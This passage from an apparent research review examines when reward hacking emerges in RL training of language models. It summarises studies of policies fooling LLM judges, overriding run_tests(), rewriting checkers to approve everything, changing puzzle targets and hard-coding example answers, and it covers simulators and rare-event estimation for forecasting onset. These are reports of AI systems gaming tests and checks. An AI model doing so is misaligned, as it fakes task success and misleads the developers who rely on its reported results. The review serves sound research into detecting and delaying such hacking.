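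The fitted slope is also uncertain. If exposure and onset correlate about as strongly on the logarithmic scale as they do by rank, the 95% interval runs from roughly −1.5 to −0.6. Steady growth is at the edge of that interval, and the other two laws are within it. The true uncertainty is larger because the 12 runs share three starting policies.

Rank correlations give a more direct comparison. They are 1 when two quantities put the runs in exactly the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Over all 14 main-run onsets, the onset step had a correlation of −0.84 with exposure. Its correlation was 0.73 with the growth time that Lyu and colleagues calculated for steady growth, ln(1 ÷ starting rate) ÷ (acceptance rate − average acceptance). Exposure orders the runs somewhat better, but with 14 onsets the 95% intervals are wide, at about 0.56 to 0.95 for exposure and 0.33 to 0.91 for growth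 time in absolute value. The growth time is also at a disadvantage because it measures how long the exploit takes to reach nearly all outputs, while onset is defined by a 5-point rise.

The two-exploit runs allow a cleaner test because four of them used the same judge and similar problems. The claim of authority started at about 2.1% with an acceptance rate of 61%, and the hollow proof at about 1.5% with 90%. Their exposures were nearly equal, and their delays were too, since each had onsets at steps 60 and 50. Under steady growth, both needed about the same rise in log-odds, but the hollow proof should have risen 1.7 times as fast, reaching onset at around step 30 or 40, because its acceptance rate was much further above the average of 21% to 22%. These four runs favour exposure fairly clearly, even with evaluations only every 10 steps.

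Across all the seeded exploits, early growth in an exploit's share, measured as a ratio, did not correlate with exposure (−0.04) and correlated only weakly with acceptance rate (0.28). If each push were simply proportional to the exploit's current share, growth should have correlated more strongly with exposure. But many of these exploits were shrinking, because the policy unlearns seeded strings that the judge rejects. A rejected exploit has almost no exposure whether it shrinks fast or slowly, so the correlation is weak evidence about how successful exploits grow.

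The choice of law matters most outside the range the group tested. If an exploit starts at 0.011%, the natural rate of all 14 kinds together, and the judge accepts it 75% of the time, the fitted formula predicts onset at about step 15,000. Steady growth, set to agree with the formula at a starting rate of 1%, predicts onset at about step 440. The three unseeded runs had no onset in 300 steps, which is consistent with both predictions. Extending those runs to 1,000 steps would help distinguish the two laws.

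### Judges without an answer key

All seven judges in this study could compare a response with the correct answer. Judges often don't have one, and the exploits then look different. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics against eight judges that saw only the problem and the proposed solution. Within a few dozen steps, the judges accepted wrong answers more often, but no pairing of policy and judge improved accuracy on separate problems by more than 4 points on average.

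The policies wrote fluent solutions containing a mistake, rather than empty strings. One solution set up every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Lyu and colleagues' detectors, which exclude any response that contains real mathematical work, would miss these solutions. Such errors also share no single string that a developer could audit.

Exposure can still be roughly measured by the number of wrong answers per step that the judge would accept at the start. For the small policy, this is about 22 of the 64 rollouts with the weakest Qwen judge and about 8 with the strongest. Wang defined onset as the step at which the acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its initial level to 100%. This happened at step 14 with the weakest judge and step 49 with the strongest. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the initial count and the onset step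 is about −0.6. The sign is as expected, but the rewards were graded scores rather than yes or no, and the relationship is weaker than the one Lyu and colleagues found for separate strings.

Wang also looked for better predictors and tested one blind on three new judges. This measure, the slope relating correctness to the judge's score at step 0, correctly predicted which judge the policy would eventually exploit more deeply in two of the three pairs. A simpler measure, how well the judge's scores separated right from wrong answers, was correct for all three pairs. A random ordering of three judges would get all three pairs right one time in six, so the test is weak evidence for either measure.

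### From seeded to natural exploits

Even for exploits that are distinct strings, the evidence for exposure as a predictor comes from 300-step runs of one small policy, with artificially raised starting rates and problems with whole-number answers. The finding may not apply in other settings, because in Deng and colleagues' coding runs a higher starting rate did not always mean an earlier onset.

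Unseeded exploitation of judges does happen elsewhere. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), Qwen3-4B was learning to answer questions with GPT-4o as judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and bold type, which raised its scores from the judge. Nothing unusual happened with other models or other mixtures of rewards in the same experiments.

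Larger batches may be one reason natural exploits surface. The policy in *From Accuracy to Robustness* produced 8,192 rollouts per iteration, 32 times as many as the policy of Lyu and colleagues. If its natural rate of exploits was the same and its judge accepted them all, its initial exposure would have been about 0.9, compared with 0.028 for Lyu and colleagues. The timing formula can't be applied unchanged, because each rewarded rollout has less effect on an update averaged over a larger batch, and the learning rates and policies may also differ.

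When exposure is this low, chance may also decide whether exploitation takes hold within the run. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs on mathematics, with different random seeds, against a yes-or-no judge. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers within about 170 steps, and the other five did not. If all ten began with the same policy and judge, their initial exposures were identical, so exposure could have predicted how likely a collapse was but not which runs would collapse.

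## Coding tasks whose tests can be cheated: demonstrations, training recipes and onset

Lyu and colleagues had to plant exploits because their policy rarely produced one on its own. In programming tasks, some small models find an exploit without that help. The grader runs code the model wrote, so the model can interfere with the grading.

### Replacing the test function

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, who also wrote *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but didn't show the function or suggest tampering with it. A plausible mistake in the environment let the model replace the real run_tests() by defining its own in its answer. An answer that passed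 earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. The researchers counted an answer as a reward hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, 0.09% of responses contained the hack or an attempt at it, or about one every four steps at 256 responses per step. In every run without countermeasures, the model discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, with discovery defined as hacks outnumbering correct solutions within a step. After 200 steps, the trained models hacked in 79% of their attempts at separate test problems, compared with about 0% for the original model. In another 14%, they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. The prompts for these problems used various names for the function that runs the tests, so the models had learned more than to write "run_tests".

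Some of the replacement tests returned without checking anything. Others printed results instead of comparing them, or checked only cases that the wrong answer got right. The group also tried a prompt that explained how the function should report errors, in case the model had misunderstood what the function was for. The model still learned to cheat within 200 steps, though it cheated in only about 21% of test responses, a figure from a single run.

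Detecting most hacks may not stop this process. In other runs, the group took away the 3 points whenever a monitor flagged a hack. A perfect monitor prevented hacking, but with a monitor that was wrong 10% of the time, hacking took over in one run out of three. In that run, the average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, while an ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5, so the model still gained by hacking problems it couldn't solve.

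### A small share of dishonest examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on another model's solutions before reinforcement learning begins, and those solutions may include exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how such exploits affect the reinforcement learning that follows. Their models receive an arithmetic puzzle as two Python files. One file contains some numbers, a target and an empty slot for an expression that uses each number once to reach the target. The other contains the function that checks the expression. The model returns both files and earns the reward if the returned checker approves the returned expression. A gold check compares the expression with the original puzzle.

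Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better at the puzzles.

The group then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. It had kept every solution that passed the checker it returned, a common way to filter such data, and about 190 of these solutions (1.2%) were exploits. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and by the final evaluation they cheated over 96% of the time. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

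When the group removed the dishonest solutions and retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero, so the dishonest demonstrations caused the hacking, not fine-tuning itself. The settings list a batch size of 32 and eight rollouts per problem. If the batch size counts problems, each step has 256 rollouts. Even at the 1.2% rate in its data, a model that copied the exploits would then produce about three per step, which is within the range of exposures that led to onset in the judge experiments.

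### What the demonstrations taught

The two kinds of training led to different exploits. All of the hacks by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained without demonstrations, changed the puzzle's target, while nearly all of those by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on demonstrations, disabled the checker. For example, one puzzle asked for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. The smaller model computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. The larger model rewrote the checker to approve everything and submitted an empty expression.

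Khalifa and colleagues conclude that demonstrations teach a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. This is plausible, since o4-mini had sometimes cheated by making the checker return "True". However, the study compares two models of different sizes, so part of the difference may come from the models. Giving the same demonstrations to the 3B model and classifying its hacks would separate the two explanations.

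The group also held the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. All three small models tested began cheating latest with 5% exploits. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% hacking with every share, so the share affected only the timing. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, hacking levelled off at about 19% and 40% respectively with 5% exploits, and at 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

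This is fairly direct evidence that a higher starting rate makes hacking begin earlier, since the model and the reinforcement learning stayed the same. But there was no equally clear gap between 10% and 20%. Fine-tuning also changes more than the starting rate. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% hacking with no demonstrations, three times its level with 5%. The honest examples may have made it better at the puzzles, or less likely to change the target, which was its own usual exploit.

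### 325 runs with two loopholes

Each of these experiments covers only a few training set-ups. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs under 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the starting policy, the training problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. The runs contain 75,399 training steps and more than 19.3 million rollouts, and took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. The starting models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

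Of the 325 runs, 305 use the loophole with the replaceable test function, again with 992 LeetCode problems. The other 20 use a loophole called "lazy". Its prompt asks for minimal code that passes the examples shown, and the grader accepts any program that does. A model can exploit this by hard-coding the example answers.

A program labels each rollout as correct, hack or other. With the replaceable tests, a rollout counts as a hack if the answer passes only its own tests. A rollout also counts as a hack if its tests are harmful, for instance because they accept a program that always returns 0, so the label covers some rollouts that solve the problem and some failed attempts at cheating. With the lazy loophole, a hack must pass every example in the prompt and fail every other test.

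With onset defined as cheating in half of all rollouts, Deng and colleagues found that a policy that cheated more often at the start could take much longer to reach onset than one that rarely cheated at first. But the runs start from only two models, one small and one larger, so comparing starting rates for the same loophole and problems also means comparing the two models. The larger model solves more problems without cheating, and its weights may respond differently to the same updates.

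### Rollouts, learning rate and prompt order

Onset varied widely even with the same starting policy. The default recipe samples 16 responses to each of 16 prompts. Doubling or quadrupling the exposure by sampling 32 or 64 responses per prompt could make onset earlier.

Lowering the learning rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003 seems to have delayed onset past the end of the run. For the recipe with the lower rate, the onset forecasts from simulation and from real runs both had an error of exactly zero. That would be very unlikely if the runs had actually reached onset, but it makes sense if none reached 50%, because the last step then counts as the onset.

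Training first on the problems that the policy solved most often, a common practice, also led to an earlier onset than many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. This fits the judge experiments, in which exploitation began only on hard problems.

The way they measure onset could also contribute. They count hacks among the current step's rollouts, so the result depends on which prompts are in that step. Suppose a policy hacks on 80% of its attempts at hard problems and 10% at easy ones. A step with equal numbers of both shows 45% hacks, which is below the threshold, while a step with only hard problems shows 80%, which is above it. Whether the policy counts as having reached onset therefore depends on the order of the prompts. Testing every run on the same fixed problems,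 as Lyu and colleagues did, would remove this effect.

### How the simulator works

Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack to forecast onset under a new recipe. In place of a language model, it stores the probabilities that a response to each training prompt will be correct, a hack or something else, and it updates them as training would.

The starting probabilities come from sampling the untrained policy, 1,024 times per prompt for the replaceable tests. The simulator converts them to logits by comparing each behaviour with "other". For a prompt with 20% correct responses, 0.1% hacks and 79.9% other responses, these are

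- correct: ln(0.200 ÷ 0.799) = −1.39
- hack: ln(0.001 ÷ 0.799) = −6.68

Training adds an offset to each logit, starting from zero. If the hack's offset reaches 3 and the other offset stays at zero, the hack's share rises from 0.1% to about 2%.

In each simulated step, the recipe determines the prompts. For each prompt, the simulator samples 16 behaviours from the current probabilities and calculates their advantages as in GRPO. A successful hack gets an advantage of 3.87 if the other 15 responses fail, but only 1.48 if four of them are correct.

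The simulator then spreads the effect of these outcomes to all prompts, including those not in the current step. It averages the advantages over the rollouts and prompts, so the single hack contributes 3.87 ÷ 256, or 0.015. A learned strength for each pair of prompts determines how much this changes the other prompt's hack logit. Each prompt has short lists of numbers for sending and receiving influence, and the simulator calculates the strength by multiplying the sender's list and the receiver's list entry by entry and adding the results. This avoids storing a strength for every combination of prompts and behaviours, which would take nearly four million numbers.

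A second set of learned strengths multiplies the offset a prompt has already built up, so earlier changes can speed up or slow down later ones. The simulator smooths the total over successive steps, scales it by the learning rate and adds it to the offsets. It then draws from the new probabilities in the next step.

Deng and colleagues fit these strengths to real reference runs by choosing the values that make the observed behaviours most likely. For a new recipe, they keep the strengths, insert the new policy's starting probabilities and repeat the simulation 100 times to get a range of possible onset steps.

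The simulator's design makes hacking grow slowly at first. When hacks are very rare on a prompt, most simulated groups contain none, so the expected direct push is proportional to hacks' current share, as under plain gradient ascent. The starting rate therefore strongly affects the simulator's results, but its average over prompts does not determine the forecast.

### Influence between prompts

The learned strengths also show which prompts help hacking spread. With the lazy loophole, the top-ranked prompt asks how many ways a grid can be coloured. The model's example answer returns the correct values for three grid sizes, including 580986 for a 5 × 5 grid, and 0 for every other size. A developer could inspect such prompts first, even if the policy cheats more often on other prompts.

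Whether cheating spreads this way may depend on the exploit and the model. EleutherAI used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and suspects that hacks were hard to elicit because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. But Deng and colleagues used models from the same family. A replacement run_tests() function works on every LeetCode problem, so rewarding it on one problem can teach a habit that works on all the others. With 26 types of exploit, the rewards may be spread across too many different hacks to teach such a habit.

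### Accuracy on recipes it had not seen

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B with one recipe, and forecast the onsets of Qwen3-4B under eight recipes. Each recipe had ten real runs for comparison. The table gives the average error in the median onset, as a percentage of the median in five of those runs. The last column uses the other five as the forecast.

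| Recipe for Qwen3-4B | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Prompts with most hacks first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Prompts with most hacks last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
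| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

An average error of 11.3% would mean missing an onset at step 100 by about 11 steps. The forecasts for judge exploits were far less precise, but they used only rates measured before training and a formula fitted to other runs, whereas the simulator had learned from ten runs with the same loophole and prompts.

The recipe with the lower learning rate makes the average look better than it should. Without it, the error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. The rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets is 0.85 over all eight recipes. If this recipe came last in both the predicted and observed orders, the correlation for the other seven is roughly 0.78. The 0.85 is also imprecise because it rests on only eight recipes, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.97.

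A simulation can predict the median onset of five real runs better than five other runs of the same recipe can, because onsets vary between repeated runs and a median of five is imprecise. Even a forecast that exactly matched the median of all ten runs would miss the median of five by about 12%, roughly half the error of the other five runs. The simulator's average error is about the same size, so this test could hardly have shown a better result.

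All the figures in the table are for the replaceable tests. Deng and colleagues show that simulated and real runs of one recipe look alike for the lazy loophole, but they don't include that loophole in these error figures.

### Choosing an order that delays hacking

Deng and colleagues also designed a collection of prompt orders by hand, used the simulator to pick the four most promising, and trained real models with them. On average, onset came 96.6% later than under four ordinary orders: random, easy prompts first, prompts with the most hacks first, and prompts with the most hacks last. For example, if onset averaged step 80 under the ordinary orders, it would average about step 157 under the chosen ones.

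Up to onset, the chosen orders produced correct, honest programs slightly more often than the ordinary ones, so the delay didn't hinder learning. The relative improvement was 4.7%, which would raise a success rate of 30% to 31.4%. But Deng and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the longer period as training "without hacking", because their definition allows almost half the rollouts to be hacks before onset.

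It is unclear how much of the delay is due to the simulator. The four chosen orders were all designed to delay hacking, and the comparison leaves out similar designs that the simulator rejected. Training with some of the rejected orders would show how much the simulator's selection added to the delay.

The rank correlation between simulated and real onsets for these eight orders was 0.79. A simulator that correctly placed all the chosen orders after the ordinary ones, but ranked the orders within each group at random, would have an expected correlation of 0.76. The result is therefore good evidence that the simulator can distinguish a promising design from an ordinary order, but weak evidence that it can rank similar designs.

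### Does the starting rate decide the onset?

Lyu and colleagues report that exposure, which includes the starting rate, predicts the first exploit and roughly when it takes hold. Deng and colleagues report that the starting rate doesn't determine onset. Both can be right because they compare different things. The judge experiments compare exploits within one run, where they share a policy, a learning rate and a set of problems, so anything that speeds up or slows down the run affects them all. The forest stories from Prime Intellect likewise came from one model and one recipe. Exploits can grow at a different speed when the policy or the recipe changes.

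A weak model can start with fewer hacks than a strong one and still come to hack in half its responses sooner. Suppose the strong model cheats in 1% of its responses and solves 60% of the problems, while the weak model cheats in 0.1% and solves 20%. If the grader accepts every hack, a hack has an expected advantage of about 0.82 in the strong model and 2.0 in the weak one. If the log-odds of hacking grow by 0.05 times that advantage per step, the strong model needs about 113 steps to reach a 50% hacking rate and the weak one about 69.

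The judge experiments show the same kind of reversal, since models did not learn highly exposed exploits on easy problems but did learn less exposed ones on hard problems. The timing formula of Lyu and colleagues also fails when applied to another recipe. In the environment of Wong, Engels and Nanda, exposure was at most 0.23, for which the formula predicts onset at about step 1,300, but discovery took no more than about 100 steps. The learning rate there was 70 times as high, and the training used LoRA adapters, which usually need higher rates.

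The different thresholds for onset also contribute. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the puzzles after demonstrations containing 5% exploits, levelled off at about 19% hacking, so it would have an onset under the 5-point rule but not under the majority rule. A policy that starts with a high hacking rate could have an early onset under one rule and a late onset under the other if the rate stops growing.

Deng and colleagues' starting rate also differs from exposure because it includes failed attempts at cheating and doesn't account for the number of rollouts per step.

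These differences resolve the contradiction, but they don't show how far the starting rate explains the onset of hacking in coding tasks. Deng and colleagues never varied that rate separately from the model. All eight recipes in their main accuracy test began with the same policy, so the test couldn't show whether the starting rate matters. Khalifa and colleagues' experiments with dishonest demonstrations come closer to a direct test, and their results suggest that models learn more frequent exploits sooner. Lyu and colleagues also cite a coding study, *CATCH* (2026), as showing that both the initial tendency to hack and the difficulty of earning the reward affect when hacking emerges.

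One observation from the lazy loophole is harder to explain by exposure, even though it concerns behaviours within the same recipe. Among early responses that passed only the examples, ordinary faulty programs were common and hard-coded answers much rarer. Both earned the full reward, yet hard-coded answers came to dominate, possibly because faulty programs pass the examples only occasionally. Counting only the programs that pass leaves out the many similar ones that fail, which training discourages. A hard-coded answer passes nearly every time, so its expected advantage is much higher. Lyu and colleagues' score, which uses the expected advantage, might therefore handle this case better than exposure, but nobody has reported the numbers needed to check.

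It's also unknown whether a simpler forecast would do as well as the simulator. Deng and colleagues compare the simulator with real runs, but not with a formula based on exposure, learning rate and the share of problems the policy solves. Prompt order would be the hardest factor for such a formula to capture, because the average exposure over all prompts is the same in every order. Calculating exposure separately for the first 20 or 50 steps would at least distinguish an order that begins with the prompts hacked most often from one that ends with them. The existing 325 runs would be enough to test such a formula.

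### What the simulator needs

To use the simulator on a new environment, a developer first needs reference runs on the same prompts, because the learned influences are specific to particular prompts. At least some of those runs should also contain the exploit often enough to show how it spreads. If a small model never finds a loophole that a larger one could find, the simulator can't learn about that loophole from the small model's runs.

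The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of Qwen3-4B at about 49 GPU-hours each. Measuring the starting probabilities takes about a million more rollouts (1,024 responses to each of 992 problems), the same number as twenty 200-step runs at the default batch size. Generating responses takes less compute than training on them, and a developer who screens many recipes for the same policy has to make this measurement only once. For two or three candidate recipes, running them directly may still take less compute.

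The method also requires a program that recognises the exploit in every rollout. When the model can replace the tests, the developer can check whether a response defines its own test function and whether those tests accept incorrect programs. An exploit without such a recognisable form would be classified as "correct" or "other", and the simulator would forecast a long period without cheating. A developer who can recognise the exploit reliably may find it simpler to repair the grader. The simulator is most useful when repair is slow or impractical, or when there are too few people to fix all the known flaws.

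## Estimating the starting rate of an exploit too rare to count

The forecasts for judges and for coding tasks both start from a count of exploits in responses sampled before reinforcement learning. When the count is zero, the developer knows the exploit is rare, but not whether it is too rare for the model to learn during the run.

### What a count of zero rules out

If a share p of the policy's responses contain an exploit, a sample of n responses contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A developer who finds no exploit in n responses can therefore be 95% confident that the starting rate is below 3 ÷ n.

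This rule gives the earlier bound of 0.075% for the 4,000 responses that Lyu and colleagues took from each policy. At that rate, the 76,800 rollouts in one of their 300-step runs would contain about 58 exploits even if training had no effect. To get the expected number below one, a developer would need about 230,000 responses without an exploit, three times as many as the run produces. The bound is looser for smaller samples, so a word missing from 640 forest stories could still have a true rate as high as the one measured for "ocean".

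An exploit that never appears in a sample of 4,000 could have a starting rate of 0.05% or 0.0005%. If the delay is inversely proportional to the starting rate, the rarer exploit takes a hundred times as long to take hold. But if the log-odds of the exploit grow steadily by 0.022 per step, as in the earlier example, the rarer exploit takes only about 210 steps longer.

The bound also assumes that the sampled prompts represent the training set. The 4,000 responses came from 250 problems. If a type of problem makes up 1% of the training set, a random draw of 250 problems has about an 8% chance of missing it. If the policy always cheated on that type, its overall rate of cheating would be 1%, far above the bound.

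### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, a researcher draws samples from a source that produces the rare event often, then weights each sample to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose a policy reasons in writing before it answers. It opens one response in 10,000 with a remark about the grader, and 30% of those responses end in an exploit. The rate of exploits that arise this way is 0.003%, or one in about 33,000 responses. Now suppose another model, the donor, opens with the same remark half the time. The researcher takes 100 openings from the donor, lets the policy continue each one, and finds 15 exploits. Each exploit gets the weight

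policy's probability of the opening ÷ donor's probability of the opening = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

The estimate is 15 × 0.0002 ÷ 100 = 0.00003, or 0.003%. It took 100 responses instead of tens of thousands.

The method works badly if the policy mostly cheats in some other way. Suppose that 0.1% of the policy's ordinary openings also lead to an exploit by accident, so the true rate is 0.103%. About 50 of the donor's 100 openings are ordinary, so there is only about a 5% chance that any of them leads to an accidental exploit. Most of the time, the estimate stays near 0.003%, about 34 times too low. When an accidental exploit occurs, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2%, about 20 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a single estimate is usually far too low.

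### Openings from a model trained to cheat

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wanted to study exploits that arise during reinforcement learning, but its Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all. The group varied the training settings and the mix of exploits, and let the models retry after feedback. In one run, the gap between the flawed checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the responses that contributed to this gap were honest attempts with bugs. The models learned to cheat faster only when the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

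The group then fine-tuned several models on examples of exploits and tested the models on other types of exploit. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still used about 25%, while Qwen used less than 5%.

For its next study, *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026), EleutherAI therefore chose GPT-OSS-20B and used supervised fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning. The study covers 26 types of exploit and has 1,200 coding problems, each with a flawed checker and a hint about the flaw. One checker skips all its tests if the program contains a certain comment, and another stores the expected outputs where the program can read them. The group fine-tuned the model on 14 types of exploit and tested it on 10 others.

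To make a donor, the group fine-tuned a second copy of the model on exploits for the test problems. The examples contained no reasoning, so the group expected the donor's reasoning to stay close to what the original model would write. When the donor could reason before answering, it still cheated about 34% of the time, and its reasoning usually revealed that it intended to cheat. The model under study then continued from the donor's first few words.

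These openings were better than the alternatives. At the first checkpoint, the model under study gave a typical five-word opening from the donor a probability of about one in 7 million, and 4.1% of the continuations cheated. It gave a typical opening written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 a probability of about one in 3 trillion, and 0.5% of the continuations cheated.

The group compared the resulting estimates with direct counts, using 64 responses per problem at the first five checkpoints and three at the others.

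| Checkpoint | Estimate by importance sampling | Direct count | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 110% | 44% | 2.5 times too high |
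| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

The last column follows from the two before it. EleutherAI's own ratios for checkpoints 6 and 25 are ten times smaller, apparently by mistake.

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3.0 in a billion and the direct count was 2.9 in 10,000. The direct count is imprecise because it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but the lower end of its 95% interval is still about 8,000 times the estimate. The estimates also moved erratically, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the counted rate rose. From checkpoint 76, the estimates were within a factor of four of the counts, though no real rate can be above 100%. By then, exploits were so common that a few dozen responses would have been enough to measure the rate.

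The early estimates failed because most of the model's first exploits looked accidental. The model seemed to reason as usual and happen to write code that the flawed checker accepted. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. The donor's openings stated a plan to cheat, so they didn't reflect how the model usually exploited the checker at that early stage.

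Four types of exploit never appeared in the direct counts before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, their estimated rate was 0.081% and their counted rate was 0.099%. These are close, but the counted rate is based on only about four exploits in 4,000 attempts. At the earlier checkpoints, about 4,000 attempts produced none, so any estimate below 0.075% would have been consistent with the data, and the counts can't show how accurate the estimates were.

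### Forecasts from the trend

Even a poor estimate of the rate might help if it rises before exploitation does. EleutherAI used the estimate's trend over the first few checkpoints to predict whether the model would later use each type of exploit in more than 10% of its responses. Six of the 16 cases crossed that threshold. The AUROC was 0.90 using checkpoints up to about step 6, and 1.00 after adding one more at about step 14, meaning that all six cases ranked above the other ten.

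Openings written by Claude gave 0.27 and 0.52, and openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model gave 0.63 and 0.82. The group also measured the probability that the model would write a particular exploit straight after the prompt, but this did no better than guessing.

EleutherAI itself calls the test too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from two control models, which the group had trained on different data without exploits. The test therefore mostly measured whether the forecast could distinguish a model being trained to cheat from models trained on something else. A developer needs to know whether a particular run will lead to cheating. Fine-tuning on examples of exploits is also a poor substitute for a run in which the model has to find them.

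The other two negative cases are more informative because they came from the same model as the six positive ones. The forecast ranked both below all six, which a random ordering would do one time in 28. EleutherAI doesn't report how well a trend in direct counts would have done, although 0.3% of responses at checkpoint 6 already contained exploits.

### Where importance sampling has worked

Importance sampling has matched direct counts in a different setting, estimating how often safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal. They then brought this version closer to the original, for example by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched counts from 10,000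 responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The rate of harmful answers may be easier to estimate than the rate of grader exploits, because the model mainly has to stop refusing, while a program can fool a checker in many ways, some of them accidental. The comparison also left out requests for which 10,000 responses contained no harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, the method estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting.

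Angell and colleagues also found that paraphrasing a request could raise Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in a million to 19%. If exploit rates are similarly sensitive to wording, a developer who edits the task prompt after measuring a starting rate needs to measure it again.

For very rare events, importance sampling may find no cases and estimate the rate as zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore argue that researchers should choose a method based on which errors do more harm. In their tests on very small models, a method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were heavily penalized. A developer who overestimates the rate of an exploit may repair a flaw unnecessarily, but may start a run that teaches the policy to cheat if the estimate is too low.

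Another approach divides the rare event into stages. If 10% of responses reach the first of four levels of severity, and 10% of the responses at each level reach the next, the final event has a probability of 0.01%. A few hundred samples at each level can measure every step. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often models write far too much, with as few as 200 evaluations. Response length provides natural stages because it rises gradually, but a program that replaces its own test function has no obvious halfway point.

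### Extrapolating from the most exploitable prompts

An exploit may be rare on average but common on a few prompts, and those prompts could be missing from the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small set of prompts to predict how likely a behaviour is on the worst prompt in a large set.

Researchers measure the probability of the behaviour on each prompt in a small set, then fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁵ among 100 prompts and 10⁻³ among 1,000, the exponent is multiplied by 0.6. The method would then predict a highest probability of 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.6%, among 10,000 prompts, and about 8% among 100,000.

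In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Jones and colleagues mostly read the probability of one specific answer directly from the model instead of counting how often it appeared. A developer could do the same for an exploit that is a fixed string, such as a lone "{". For a coding exploit that a model can write in thousands of ways, the probability of one version is a poor guide to the total, which may be why this approach failed in EleutherAI's forecasts.

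*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

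Schwarzer and Niekum show that a forecast can be far too low when the large set contains a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that the small set lacks, because the line then describes only the common prompts. Angell and colleagues forecast worst cases accurately, but they seem to have split paraphrases of the same 309 requests at random between the two sets, so nearly every request would have appeared in both. A training set with a few unusually exploitable problems is closer to Schwarzer and Niekum's case.

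### Warning signs during the run

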